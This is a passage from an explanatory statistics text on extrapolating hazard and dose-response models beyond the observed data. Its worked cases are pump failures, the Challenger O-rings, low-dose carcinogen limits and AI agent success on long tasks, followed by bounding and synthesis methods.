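| Levels off | S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 8 failures per 1,000 unit-years | −0.04 | 7.8 |
| Rises steadily | Straight line | −0.34 | 9.4 |
| Has a threshold | Straight line whose slope doubles at load 3 | +0.13 | 13 |
| Accelerates | Log-linear | 0 | 38 |
| Accelerates faster | Log hazard linear in the square of the load | −0.64 | 408 |

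The engineer chose the ceiling of 8 herself, and a model without a ceiling fits her data almost equally well. She has even less evidence about a threshold above load 4, because it would not affect her data. Adding a tenfold jump at load 6 to any of these models would multiply its prediction at load 8 by ten without changing its log-likelihood. She can decide whether to include such a jump only from what she knows about pumps, such as whether some part is likely to fail at that load.

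She should fix the set of models before she sees any predictions at the target. King (2005), in *Model Dependence in Counterfactual Inference*, describes a researcher who runs 100 or 1,000 regressions, publishes perhaps five, and decides which is correct only after looking at the estimates. The published results may then show only that some model supports the researcher's favourite hypothesis. An engineer whose company wants to sell the pumps could do the same by dropping the last row of the table as unrealistic. Dropping it may be right, but her reason should be one she could have given beforehand, such as a physical limit on how fast wear can increase with load.

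Finally, she should report every model's prediction along with its fit. The predictions here range from 8 to 408 failures per 1,000 unit-years, and the uncertainty is at least this large unless she can rule out some of the models. This range is not a confidence interval. The five models are not a random sample of possible models, so the range has no known probability of containing the true hazard. Each prediction also has its own sampling error.

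A range this wide can still be enough for a decision. If the customer can tolerate at most 5 failures per 1,000 unit-years, all five estimates exceed that limit, and the engineer should advise against running the pumps at load 8. If the limit is 20, three of the estimates are below it and two are above, and the engineer cannot tell from the data at loads 1 to 4 which models are right.

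## Three cases: cold O-rings, low doses and long AI tasks

The pump data are invented, so nobody can find out which of the five estimates at load 8, all between 8 and 408, was right. Analysts have faced the same problem with real data. In the best-known case, they looked back after the Challenger disaster at what the people who approved the launch could have learned from the data.

### Cold O-rings

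On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off, killing its crew of seven. Investigators traced the explosion to one of the six field joints in its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against hot gas. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31 °F, just below freezing. The 23 earlier flights had all launched at between 53 °F and 81 °F (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*). The forecast was therefore 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the earlier launches spanned only 28 degrees.

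A booster joint is at risk only during a launch, so launches replace hours as the unit of time. In discrete time, the hazard is the probability of failure at the next launch, given that every earlier launch succeeded. If this probability is p at each launch, the chance of surviving n launches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative hazard of one launch is −ln(1 − p).

A regression of a yes-or-no outcome on temperature, with one row per joint per launch, is thus a hazard model. Its functional form is the link, the equation that connects the probability to a straight line in the temperature T. Two common links are

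logit: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

complementary log-log: ln(−ln(1 − p)) = a + bT.

The complementary log-log link makes the cumulative hazard of a launch log-linear in temperature, and the logit link does the same for the odds of failure. The two give nearly the same curve when p is small, because the odds and the cumulative hazard are then both close to p. Under the probit link, which uses the normal distribution, p falls towards zero faster as the temperature rises.

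Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the first major statistical analysis in 1989, using only data available the night before the launch. As Draper recounts, they treated the six joints on each of 23 flights as 138 independent trials and fitted a logit with temperature as the only covariate. Their distribution for the probability that a primary O-ring would erode at 31 °F had a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper calculates that this distribution contains about as much information as observations of three joints at 31 °F, although no joints had been observed at that temperature.

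NASA's tally of 171 field joints lists six with some erosion of the primary O-ring, and all six had still sealed. For gas to escape, the secondary O-ring had to fail too, and no secondary O-ring in a field joint had ever eroded. Dalal and his co-authors combined the steps from erosion to failure and put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31 °F, compared with about 2% at 60 °F. The estimate for the first step rests on a few eroded joints and those for the later steps on even less data, so the 13% is much less certain than the claim that cold raised the risk.

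Even in warm weather, the shuttle's record was weak evidence of safety. Twenty-three launches without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the probability of a catastrophe per launch, and that bound applies only to the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown.

Draper refitted the erosion data with six models and weighted each by how well it explained them, starting from equal prior weights.

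| Model | Mean probability of erosion per joint at 31 °F | Weight after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.97 | 28% |
| Logit | 0.90 | 29% |
| Probit | 0.85 | 30% |
| Logit, with the pressure of a leak test added | 0.88 | 6% |
| Logit, with a quadratic in temperature | 0.54 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The first five models fit well and almost coincide between 53 °F and 81 °F. The quadratic model's mean of 0.54 is a misleading summary because most of its probability is close to 0 or 1. The data do not show which way the curve bends, so under this model either nearly every joint would erode or hardly any would. The weighted average of all six models has the same mean as the original analysis, 0.88, but its 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 1. Draper estimates that this average contains about as much information as one joint observed at 31 °F.

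Michael Lavine had already argued in 1991 that the logit made the extrapolation look too precise. He showed that other links gave different answers, then dropped the link and assumed only that the joints were independent and that the risk never falls as the temperature drops. Under those assumptions, all probabilities of erosion at 31 °F from 0.33 to 1 fit the data equally well, and better than any lower value. The lower limit is the estimate for the coldest flight.

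Both physical reasoning and statistics support the direction of the effect. O-rings are made of rubber, and engineers had strong reasons to expect them to seal less well in the cold. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits a logit model in which the odds of damage rise by about 12% for every degree of cooling. Going from 53 °F to 31 °F multiplies the odds by 12.7, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 97. The whole interval is above 1, so the data support the direction the engineers expected, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the upper end is nearly 60 times the lower end. The same page gives a probability of damage per O-ring of 0.82 at 31 °F, or 0.99 with another textbook's version of the data, which seems to count slightly different things. The definition of damage therefore affected the estimate about as much as the choice of link did.

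The debate on the night before the launch never reached the choice of a link. Simonoff (1999) criticises a plot that shows the seven flights with O-ring damage but omits the 16 without. Those 16 flights are exposure without events, and a hazard cannot be estimated from events alone. In a plot of all 23 flights, damage clearly becomes more common as the temperature falls, with one exception, a Challenger flight the previous autumn. *Examples and applications* quotes the commission that investigated the accident, which concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the correlation.

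Two later papers don't try to find the right equation in the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz argue that models such as the logit are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the sampled range. They have experts judge how each element of a Bayesian model should change at 31 °F, and they calculate a separate probability of damage for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. Decision-makers can then pick a value, or a lower bound, that matches the experts' judgement. The forecast still depends on an assumption, but it is made by people who know about rubber.

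Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, separates uncertainty about the model within the data range from uncertainty beyond it, and writes that the second kind "cannot be data driven". He ranks links by how pessimistic they are and lets decision makers choose according to their outlook. According to an editorial by Xuming He (2008), *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook*, some discussants objected that this approach lacks a model-independent loss function, which would state how bad each possible error would be. The objection is serious because someone who picks a pessimistic link on the grounds that losing a crew is worse than delaying a launch has already built that harm into the probability, and anyone who then weighs the probability against the harm counts it twice.

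He also calls the right decision in this example uncontroversial. Draper's wider set of models only strengthened the case against launching, because it did not make the risk look acceptable. The outcome adds little information about the size of the risk. One loss in one launch is 6.5 times as probable if the risk was 13% as if it was 2%, but it is more probable still if the risk was 60%.

### Low doses

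Regulators who set limits on carcinogens also extrapolate, but they need to estimate the size of the risk as well as its direction. Animal tests use doses far above those people are usually exposed to, because a test with a few dozen animals per group can detect only common effects. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the 3/n bound on the risk is 6%. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million tumour-free animals.

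Suppose that no animal develops a tumour without the chemical, 10% do at a quarter of the top dose and 50% do at the top dose. If d is the dose as a fraction of the top dose, a toxicologist might fit four standard models. The probit and logit models make the transformed risk linear in the logarithm of d. The Weibull model sets the lifetime cumulative hazard to bdᵏ. The multistage model comes from the idea that a cell turns cancerous in several steps, some of which the chemical speeds up. With two such steps, the cumulative hazard is

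H(d) = q₁d + q₂d², with q₁ and q₂ not negative,

and the lifetime risk is 1 − exp(−H(d)), as for the pumps. Each model has two coefficients and can match the two observed risks exactly.

| Model | Risk at half the top dose | Risk at a thousandth of the top dose | Dose with a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 26% | 1 in 12 billion | 1/171 of the top dose |
| Logit | 25% | 1 in 57,000 | 1/6,100 |
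| Weibull | 24% | 1 in 17,000 | 1/20,000 |
| Multistage | 23% | 1 in 3,000 | 1/331,000 |

A group at half the top dose would need about 600 animals to separate the first model from the last by two standard errors. Yet the safe doses calculated from these two models differ by a factor of nearly 2,000.

The models disagree because their risks approach zero at different rates, which are not visible at a quarter of the top dose. At low doses, q₁d in the multistage model is much larger than q₂d², so halving the dose halves the risk. The risk falls as the dose to the power 1.36 in the Weibull model here, and as the dose to the power 1.58 in the logit. The probit risk falls faster than any power of the dose.

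One biological argument for a straight line at low doses is that many tumours arise without the chemical, which may add to a process already under way. The first small dose then does not start from the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose the probit curve is correct, but other causes already have the same effect as 5% of the top dose. The extra risk from a small dose d is then roughly the slope of the curve at 0.05 multiplied by d, or about 0.16d. The one-in-a-million dose falls from 1/171 of the top dose to about 1/160,000. The same reasoning works for any smooth curve that is rising at the background level, so the choice among the four models matters less. But it does not apply to a chemical that causes tumours by a separate route, for example by damaging tissue only above a certain dose.

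For most chemicals, nobody knows the mechanism well enough to settle this, so regulators fall back on a policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually fits a model only within the range of the data, chooses a dose near the bottom of that range, and draws a straight line from there to zero. It departs from the line if there is good evidence that the chemical works in another way. In the example, a line from the 10% risk at a quarter of the top dose puts the one-in-a-million risk at 1/400,000 of the top dose, which is stricter than all four models. In practice the agency usually starts from a lower confidence limit on the dose, which makes the result stricter still.

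The agency chose this default because it protects health when the mechanism is unknown. It is defensible for setting a limit, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people will fall ill. If the probit model were right, with no background process, the permitted dose would be more than 2,000 times lower than necessary. Cornforth and colleagues found an error in the same direction with their moth larvae. They could check their predictions because these were death rates of around 10%, whereas no feasible animal test could check a risk of one in a million.

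### Long AI tasks

An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on tasks that it has also timed humans doing. It summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. People often want to know how agents would do on longer tasks. For example, an employer may ask how often an agent with a one-hour horizon would finish a full day's work.

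A simple answer comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He treats failure as an event with a constant hazard per minute of human working time. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord gives a possible mechanism, in which a long task is a chain of subtasks and a failure in any one of them ruins the whole.

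Ord tested the idea on data from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and found that the exponential curve fitted about as well overall as METR's log-logistic curve, which has one more coefficient. The best agent in the data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error. He presented the result as suggestive and noted that nobody had yet formally compared the two curves.

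Later analyses supported a falling hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A shape parameter below 1 means the hazard declines as the task goes on. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates systematically decline.

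The choice between these curves matters little near the 50% horizon, h, but a great deal beyond it. The Weibull curve with shape k is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ). At eight times the horizon, a constant hazard (k = 1) gives a success probability of 2^(−8), or 0.4%. With k = 0.7, 8⁰·⁷ is about 4.3, so the probability is 2^(−4.3), or 5%.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
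|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| ½ | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |
| 32 | Below 0.001% | 0.04% | 3% |

If an employer gave the one-hour agent a thousand day-long tasks, the expected number of successes would be about 4, 51 or 111, depending on the curve. For an older agent, METR's suite may contain tasks of that length, so someone can count the successes directly. For a new agent whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite, the bottom rows are extrapolation.

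The curves also disagree about how short tasks must be for an agent to reach the high reliability people want. Under a constant hazard, an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon. The fraction is 1/99 under the log-logistic curve and about 1/420 under the Weibull curve.

#### What the success curve cannot show

These analyses treat task length as survival time, but it is a covariate. METR gives the agent many different tasks of various lengths and records whether it succeeds at each one, not when it fails. To read the curve as the hazard over the course of a single task, we have to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a four-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. We cannot test it with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

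Even if the assumption holds, differences between tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 0.2 failures per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2. The agent succeeds on 48% of one-hour tasks, 34% of two-hour tasks, 22% of four-hour tasks and 10% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as a single survival curve would calculate a hazard of 0.74 per hour in the first hour, 0.33 in the second and 0.20 from the fourth hour on. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks on which the agent succeeds are easy. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. He also suggested that mixing people of different ability might explain why human success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. The human success rate is still over 20% at 12 hours,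 where the half-life rule gives about 6%.

Zhao proves a general version. In his model, every task has its own difficulty Z, and the probability of success on a task of length t is

exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ),

where s is a scale and k describes how the hazard changes within the task. A value of k below 1 means that it falls, 1 that it stays constant and above 1 that it rises. If the curve across tasks is a Weibull with shape 0.7, some distribution of difficulty will reproduce it exactly for any k of 0.7 or more. The fitted shape is therefore only a lower limit on k. However many tasks METR adds, a curve of this kind cannot rule out a hazard that rises within every one of them.

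#### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task give information that the curve does not. If two runs of a task are independent, the probability that both succeed is exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, k = 1 and the factor is 2, so the agent should succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both figures are 34%. The matching length is less than double if the hazard rises within a task and more than double if it falls.

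Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, covering 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no agent's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1, so there was no clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest agents in the first release, the intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, which uses the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. Under a constant hazard, this length would be the ordinary 50% horizon divided by 4. On average, it was the horizon divided by only about 2.3 or 2.4, as a rising hazard would also produce.

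The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the evidence against inferring a decline from the curve. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but runs that METR launches together may share a fault in the computing set-up. Such a fault would make them succeed or fail together more often, and the hazard would seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compares runs from different batches, and the result for the five agents in the first release comes from these comparisons. In the second release, only five leading agents have enough such runs, and three of them have intervals below 1. The method also assumes that difficulty per unit of length has the same distribution for short and long tasks.

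The results also depend on how METR measured human working time. With every task in the second release included, nine of the ten leading agents have intervals for k below 1. When Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing and drops those with estimated times, none of the ten does. He also acknowledges that a k above 1 might mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it.

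Which of these questions matters depends on the decision. The employer who wants to know how many day-long tasks an agent will finish needs the curve across tasks, whatever the hazard within each one. A supervisor deciding whether to let an agent continue after a successful first hour needs the hazard within the task. In the example above of easy and hard tasks, a successful first hour raises the chance that the task is easy from 50% to 86%, if the prefix assumption holds. The supervisor can then expect fewer failures, even though the agent has not become more reliable at that task.

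### How each choice was made

In the O-ring case, knowledge of rubber ruled out the curves in which cold weather was harmless, and every remaining model predicted a risk too high to justify launching, so nobody needed to choose between the link functions. If the decision had depended on whether the risk of catastrophe was 5% or 20%, the same knowledge would not have been enough. A ground test of joints at 31 °F would have been the obvious way to find out without putting a crew at risk.

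Regulators of carcinogens need a number that they cannot get by testing at the target dose, so they adopted a rule about which error to prefer. They can set the rule aside if there is evidence about how a particular chemical causes cancer. Without such evidence, two agencies with different attitudes to risk could set very different limits from the same animal data, and the data could not show that either was wrong.

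New data could help much more with AI agents. Unlike catastrophes, failures at a task are frequent and usually do little harm, so researchers can run the same task many times. Zhao proposes doing this with tasks cut off at several lengths, which would test the prefix assumption directly. Researchers could measure the success rate on day-long tasks without any theory of the hazard, provided they had such tasks and someone to pay for the runs. But agents improve quickly, and a suite with tasks up to eight times as long as one agent's horizon may barely reach the horizon of its successor.

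## Use bounds and outside information in place of extrapolation

The five models of the engineer's failure records give hazards at load 8 ranging from 8 to 408 failures per 1,000 unit-years. Each model specifies the whole hazard curve between loads 4 and 8, which is much more than she knows. She can assume less and accept a range or a one-sided limit, or she can look for information about load 8 outside her records. It makes sense to start with the option that assumes least, because each further assumption narrows the answer even if the assumption is false.

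### Restrict the question to the observed range

If the engineer gives a hazard only for loads 1 to 4, she needs no assumption about load 8. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same choice in medicine. A trial of an HIV treatment may admit only patients whose CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that the virus destroys, is below some threshold. Doctors want to know how well the treatment works in everyone with HIV, but the trial can never include patients above the threshold, which is a structural positivity violation. The trial can still give a valid estimate for patients below the threshold.

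The objection to restricting the estimate is that doctors must still either treat patients above the threshold or leave them untreated. Zivich and colleagues point out that abstaining from a decision is itself a decision. Withholding the treatment harms these patients if it would have helped them, and offering it harms them if its effect reverses above the threshold. Doctors can't learn which is the case from the restricted estimate.

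This objection is weaker if someone can prevent the exposure. If the engineer certifies the pumps only up to load 4 and customers obey the limit, nobody needs the hazard at load 8. But a refinery that has to move the fluid anyway will use another pump, perhaps one with an even shorter record, and her refusal to give an estimate won't make the refinery any safer.

Another way to narrow the question is to drop the covariate that causes the problem, which assumes that it doesn't change the effect. *Transportability without positivity* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, compared both restrictions in a simulation and in an example about testing for sexually transmitted infections, and neither gave an accurate answer to the original question.

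### Assume that the hazard never falls

People often know whether a hazard rises or falls with a covariate, but not how fast. Suppose the pumps' hazard never falls as the load rises, a property called monotonicity. The hazard at load 8 is then at least 5 failures per 1,000 unit-years, the rate at load 4, but monotonicity gives no upper bound. At load 0.5, the hazard is at most 1 failure per 1,000 unit-years, the rate at load 1.

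The 5 is an estimate from 50 failures in 10,000 unit-years, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 3.9. If a customer can tolerate at most 3 failures per 1,000 unit-years, the engineer can advise against load 8 without choosing an equation. If the customer can tolerate 20, monotonicity doesn't settle whether load 8 is acceptable.

A record without failures also gives an upper bound only for the tested load and lower loads. If pumps had run for 1,000 unit-years at load 4 without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3 per 1,000 unit-years at load 4. Monotonicity would extend that bound to every lower load, but not to load 5. A manufacturer can therefore get an upper bound for customer use without estimating a slope, but only if its tests cover loads at least as high as those customers will use.

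With two covariates, monotonicity can bound the hazard at a target from both sides even if the target is outside the convex hull. The engineer had run pumps at five combinations of temperature and pressure, and the combination (2,4) was outside their hull. If the hazard never falls as either covariate rises, the hazard at (2,4) is at least that at (2,1), where the temperature is the same and the pressure is lower, and at most that at (4,4), where the temperature is higher and the pressure is the same. These bounds don't require an equation for the hazard, but the range between them may be wide.

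All five models of the hazard at load 8 satisfy monotonicity, so monotonicity is a weaker assumption than any of them, but it can still be false. A pump may run badly when nearly idle as well as when overloaded. Customers may also service heavily loaded pumps more often, in which case the recorded hazard could fall as load rises even though load damages the pumps.

### Assume that the hazard changes no faster than in the data

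To get an upper limit at load 8, the engineer has to limit how steeply the hazard can rise. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take that limit from the data. They assume that the slope outside the observed range is never greater than the largest slope inside it and never less than the smallest. With one covariate, an observed value x₀ and a target x above it, this gives

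f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀),

where f is the function of interest and m and M are its smallest and largest slopes within the data. Every x₀ gives a valid pair of limits, so the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. With one covariate and a target beyond the data, both come from the observation at the edge. With several covariates, a distant observation can give tighter limits than a near one if the function's slope hardly varies in the direction that separates it from the target.

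If the hazard never falls within the data, m is zero or more, so the assumption implies monotonicity. When m is positive, the assumption is much stronger than monotonicity, because the hazard has to keep rising and cannot level off. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that functions satisfying the assumption come arbitrarily close to both limits, so tightening the limits requires further assumptions.

The engineer's observed hazards of 1, 2, 3 and 5 failures per 1,000 unit-years rise by 1, 1 and 2 from one load to the next. She already had an upper limit of 13 at load 8, which comes from adding four more increases of 2 to the last observed hazard. Adding four increases of 1 instead gives a lower limit of 9.

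She could equally well apply the assumption to the log of the hazard, since most survival models are linear on that scale. The hazard grows by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.67 from one load to the next. If it grows by a factor between 1.5 and 2 at each of the four further steps, it ends up between 25 and 80. She could also take logs of both hazard and load, as in the power law.

| Slopes that the engineer bounds | Smallest and largest in the data | Hazard at load 8 (failures per 1,000 unit-years) |
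|---|---|---|
| Hazard against load | 1 to 2 per unit of load | 9 to 13 |
| Log hazard against log load | Exponent of 1 to 1.8 | 10 to 17 |
| Log hazard against load | Factor of 1.5 to 2 per unit of load | 25 to 80 |

The first and last ranges do not overlap, although both come from the same four rates and the same rule that the curve gets no steeper. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming a functional form, which is a looser assumption than an equation but still decides the result. The engineer can't use the data to choose the scale, because the slopes can be calculated equally well on all three.

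Pfister and Bühlmann also let the analyst bound the change in the slope instead of the slope itself. The engineer's steps of 1, 1 and 2 grow by 0 and then by 1. If each later step exceeds the one before it by between 0 and 1, the hazard at load 8 is between 13 and 23. On the original scale, this range and the one she got by bounding the slope share only the value 13.

These bounds can also be narrow merely because the data are sparse, since the method gives a wide range only if the slope visibly varies within the data. The pumps that ran only at 20 °C and 30 °C give a single slope, so m and M are equal and the range at 60 °C shrinks to one number. That number is 15 failures per 10,000 hours on the hazard scale, the same as the straight-line extrapolation, or 48 on the log scale, the same as the log-linear one.

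The ranges in the table also leave out sampling error in the observed rates. The largest step on the hazard scale is estimated from 30 and 50 failures, so the upper limit of 13 has a standard error of about 4, and an approximate 95% interval around it reaches 21. On the log scale, the factor of 2 is estimated from only 10 and 20 failures. Its error compounds over four steps, so the interval around the limit of 80 reaches about 1,700. To allow for both kinds of uncertainty, Pfister and Bühlmann combine the lower confidence limit of the lower bound with the upper confidence limit of the upper bound.

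#### How the bounds did in tests

Pfister and Bühlmann first tested their method on simulated data with two or eight covariates, leaving a quarter of each covariate's range empty. The estimated bounds approached the true ones as the sample grew, with each of the three flexible regression methods used to fit the starting curve. Linear regression did not work as a starting point because it could not fit the curvature in the data.

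They also compared the width of the bounds with distance to the nearest observation as warning signs of large prediction errors. Half of the test points lay in regions with data. When they ranked all the points by distance, errors rose sharply after the first half. Ranking by width kept errors small for about three quarters of the points, because the bounds nearly met in some of the empty regions. This is a useful improvement on distance alone, but the simulations were designed to satisfy the slope assumption.

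The tests on real data are more informative. One dataset relates the dry weight of a tree's leaves to the area of its crown, and the other relates the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, to measurements such as shell length. Pfister and Bühlmann sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, divided it into eight slices, and predicted each slice from the other seven with intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Standard intervals contained too few outcomes in some slices, even though the same methods did well when the slices were random. Intervals that used the slope bounds avoided this but were slightly too wide.

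This is good evidence for short gaps, but six of the eight slices in such a design have data on both sides, and the two at the ends lie right next to the data. Load 8, in contrast, is farther from load 4 than load 4 is from load 1. Pfister and Bühlmann say the assumption cannot be checked, but they find it encouraging that the intervals performed well on real data.

### Join a statistical model to outside knowledge

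Zivich and colleagues propose using a statistical model where data exist and a mathematical model where they do not. The mathematical model comes from other sources, such as laboratory studies, trials of similar treatments or the judgement of specialists. They call the combination a synthesis. One version adds the two models together:

effect at V = s(V) + m(V),

where V is the covariate, s is the model fitted to the trial, and m is a correction that applies only outside the trial's range. For a trial limited to CD4 counts up to 300, s might be a straight line and m a change in its slope above 300. If outside sources support only a range of values for the correction, the analyst reports the lowest and highest results. If they support a probability distribution, the analyst draws from it many times and reports an interval.

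Ordinary extrapolation is the special case in which m is zero, so an analyst who extends the fitted line beyond 300 treats it as certain that no correction is needed. Zivich and colleagues conclude that analysts who reject synthesis because outside knowledge is weak have no better justification for extrapolating. Those analysts can at least replace the fixed value of zero for m with a range centred on zero.

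For the pumps, the log-linear model multiplies the hazard by 1.66 for each unit of load, and extending it to load 8 gives 38 failures per 1,000 unit-years. Suppose a specialist in pump wear judges that each unit beyond load 4 could multiply the hazard by between 1.2 and 2. The hazard at load 8 would then be between about 10 and 80 failures per 1,000 unit-years. This range is wide, but it comes from a judgement about heavily loaded pumps that other specialists can dispute.

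#### A simulated trial

Zivich and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 simulated pairs of samples, each with 1,000 people in the trial and 1,000 from the target population. The trial excluded people with CD4 counts above 300, who made up about half of the target population. The goal was to estimate the treatment's average effect on CD4 counts a year later. In one scenario, the benefit increased linearly with the starting CD4 count, both below and above 300. In the other, it stopped rising at 300 and fell above 800.

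| Method | Bias, same line throughout | Coverage of 95% intervals | Bias, benefit levels off | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict to counts up to 300 | −19% | 0% | −10% | 0% |
| Ignore the starting count | −24% | 0% | −17% | 2% |
| Extrapolate the fitted line | +1% | 95% | +22% | 7% |
| Synthesis with accurate outside information | +2% | 94% | +1% | 95% |
| Synthesis with a range centred on zero | +2% | 100% | +23% | 95% |

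Extrapolation did well when the linear trend continued beyond the observed range and badly otherwise, and the trial data could not show which was the case. The restricted estimate had the narrowest intervals, but they almost never contained the average effect in the whole population. The estimate was right for people below 300, so it fails only if someone applies it to everyone.

The last row shows the effect of allowing for a range of slope changes without knowing the true correction. When the benefit levelled off, the estimate was as biased as plain extrapolation, but the average width of the interval rose from 28 cells to 73 and its coverage from 7% to 95%. The improved coverage depended on the range being wide enough. The range allowed the slope to change by up to 0.3 in either direction at each of two points, and the true changes were −0.2 and −0.3. A range half as wide would have excluded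 both.

Zivich and colleagues obtained the accurate outside information by simulating a separate randomised experiment on 2,000 people from the whole target population. This information is unusually good, and anyone with a real experiment like it would have little need to extrapolate from the trial. The simulation shows that the method combines good information correctly, but Zivich and colleagues warn that invalid information can bias the result.

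#### Women with HIV

The real example compares two-drug with one-drug therapy. The trial data cover 276 women with starting CD4 counts from 124 to 771. A cohort of 1,932 American women, with counts from 0 to 1,972, represents the target population. In this cohort, 71% of the women had counts within the trial's range, 20% below it and 9% above it.

From early studies of the drugs, Zivich and colleagues judged that adding the second drug would change the CD4 count at 20 weeks by between −20 and +150 cells per cubic millimetre in women below the range, and by between −20 and +100 in women above it. Within the range, the statistical model gave an average gain of 78. The limits for the whole population are then simple weighted averages:

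lower limit: 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × (−20) + 0.09 × (−20) ≈ 50

upper limit: 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94.

With sampling error included, the interval runs from 23 to 120. Plain extrapolation gives an estimate of 51 with an interval from −47 to 150, which does not exclude harm. Nobody knows the true average in this population, so we cannot tell whether either interval covers it. But the conclusion that the second drug helps on average does not depend much on the judgement of −20, because the average effect outside the range would have to be about −190 to cancel the gain inside it.

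This robustness comes from the 71% of women for whom the trial provides data. For a woman with a starting count of 1,000, the answer is just the assumed range of −20 to +100. The engineer is in the same position as that woman's doctor, because she wants the hazard at a single load outside her data, not an average over mostly observed loads. A synthesis can make her assumptions explicit and supply a starting value at load 4, but the rest of the answer comes from outside knowledge.

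For a firm bound, *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) requires anchors, which are approximate functions, such as physics-based simulators or historical models, each with a guaranteed limit on its error in the region without data. Suppose a simulator predicts 20 failures per 1,000 unit-years at load 8 and is guaranteed to be within 8 failures of the true rate, so the hazard is between 12 and 28. If records of an older design add a guaranteed range of 20 to 40, the hazard must be between 20 and 28. The guarantee is hard to obtain, because few people could certify a simulator for conditions in which nobody has run a pump.

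### Let the hazard vary where there are no data

An analyst without outside knowledge can still avoid a falsely narrow interval by letting the hazard change beyond the data. *survextrap* (Jackson, 2023) describes software that does this for survival over time. The software builds the hazard from smooth overlapping curves, each covering the period around a few knots. The hazard is constant after the last knot, which is placed by default at the last event in the data. If the analyst moves that knot to 20 years, the hazard can rise or fall smoothly until then.

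Jackson applied both versions to patients with head and neck cancer who had radiotherapy in a trial with five years of follow-up. The aim was to estimate the average number of years lived during the first 20.

| Data and assumption after five years | Average years lived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only, constant hazard | 5.1 | 4.0 to 6.7 |
| Trial only, hazard free to vary | 5.1 | 3.8 to 7.1 |
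| Trial and cancer registry, hazard free to vary | 5.8 | 5.0 to 6.6 |

Both trial-only versions model the first five years in the same way. Letting the later hazard vary widens the interval by about a fifth. The increase is modest partly because most of these patients died within five years, so the later hazard applies to few of them. Adding data from the registry, which followed similar patients for up to 25 years, then halves the width because the later hazard no longer depends on an assumption.

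*A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (Timmins, Torabi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the default can matter over a longer period. The study simulated 1,000 trials modelled on the same cancer patients, with a true average of 6.2 years lived over 40 years. With a constant excess hazard after the trial, the estimates were 1.2 years too low on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Adding knots to let the hazard vary nearly doubled the standard deviation of the estimate and raised coverage to 99%, but the estimates were still about a year too low.

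Outside data removed the error if they described the right patients. If the outside patients' hazard was 20% too high or too low, the data still reduced the average error to between 0.5 and 0.7 years. But coverage then fell to 74% and 72%, below that of the constant-hazard default, because the model assumed that the outside patients had the same hazard as the trial patients. If the engineer borrows records from a similar pump, she should add uncertainty for the difference between the two designs.

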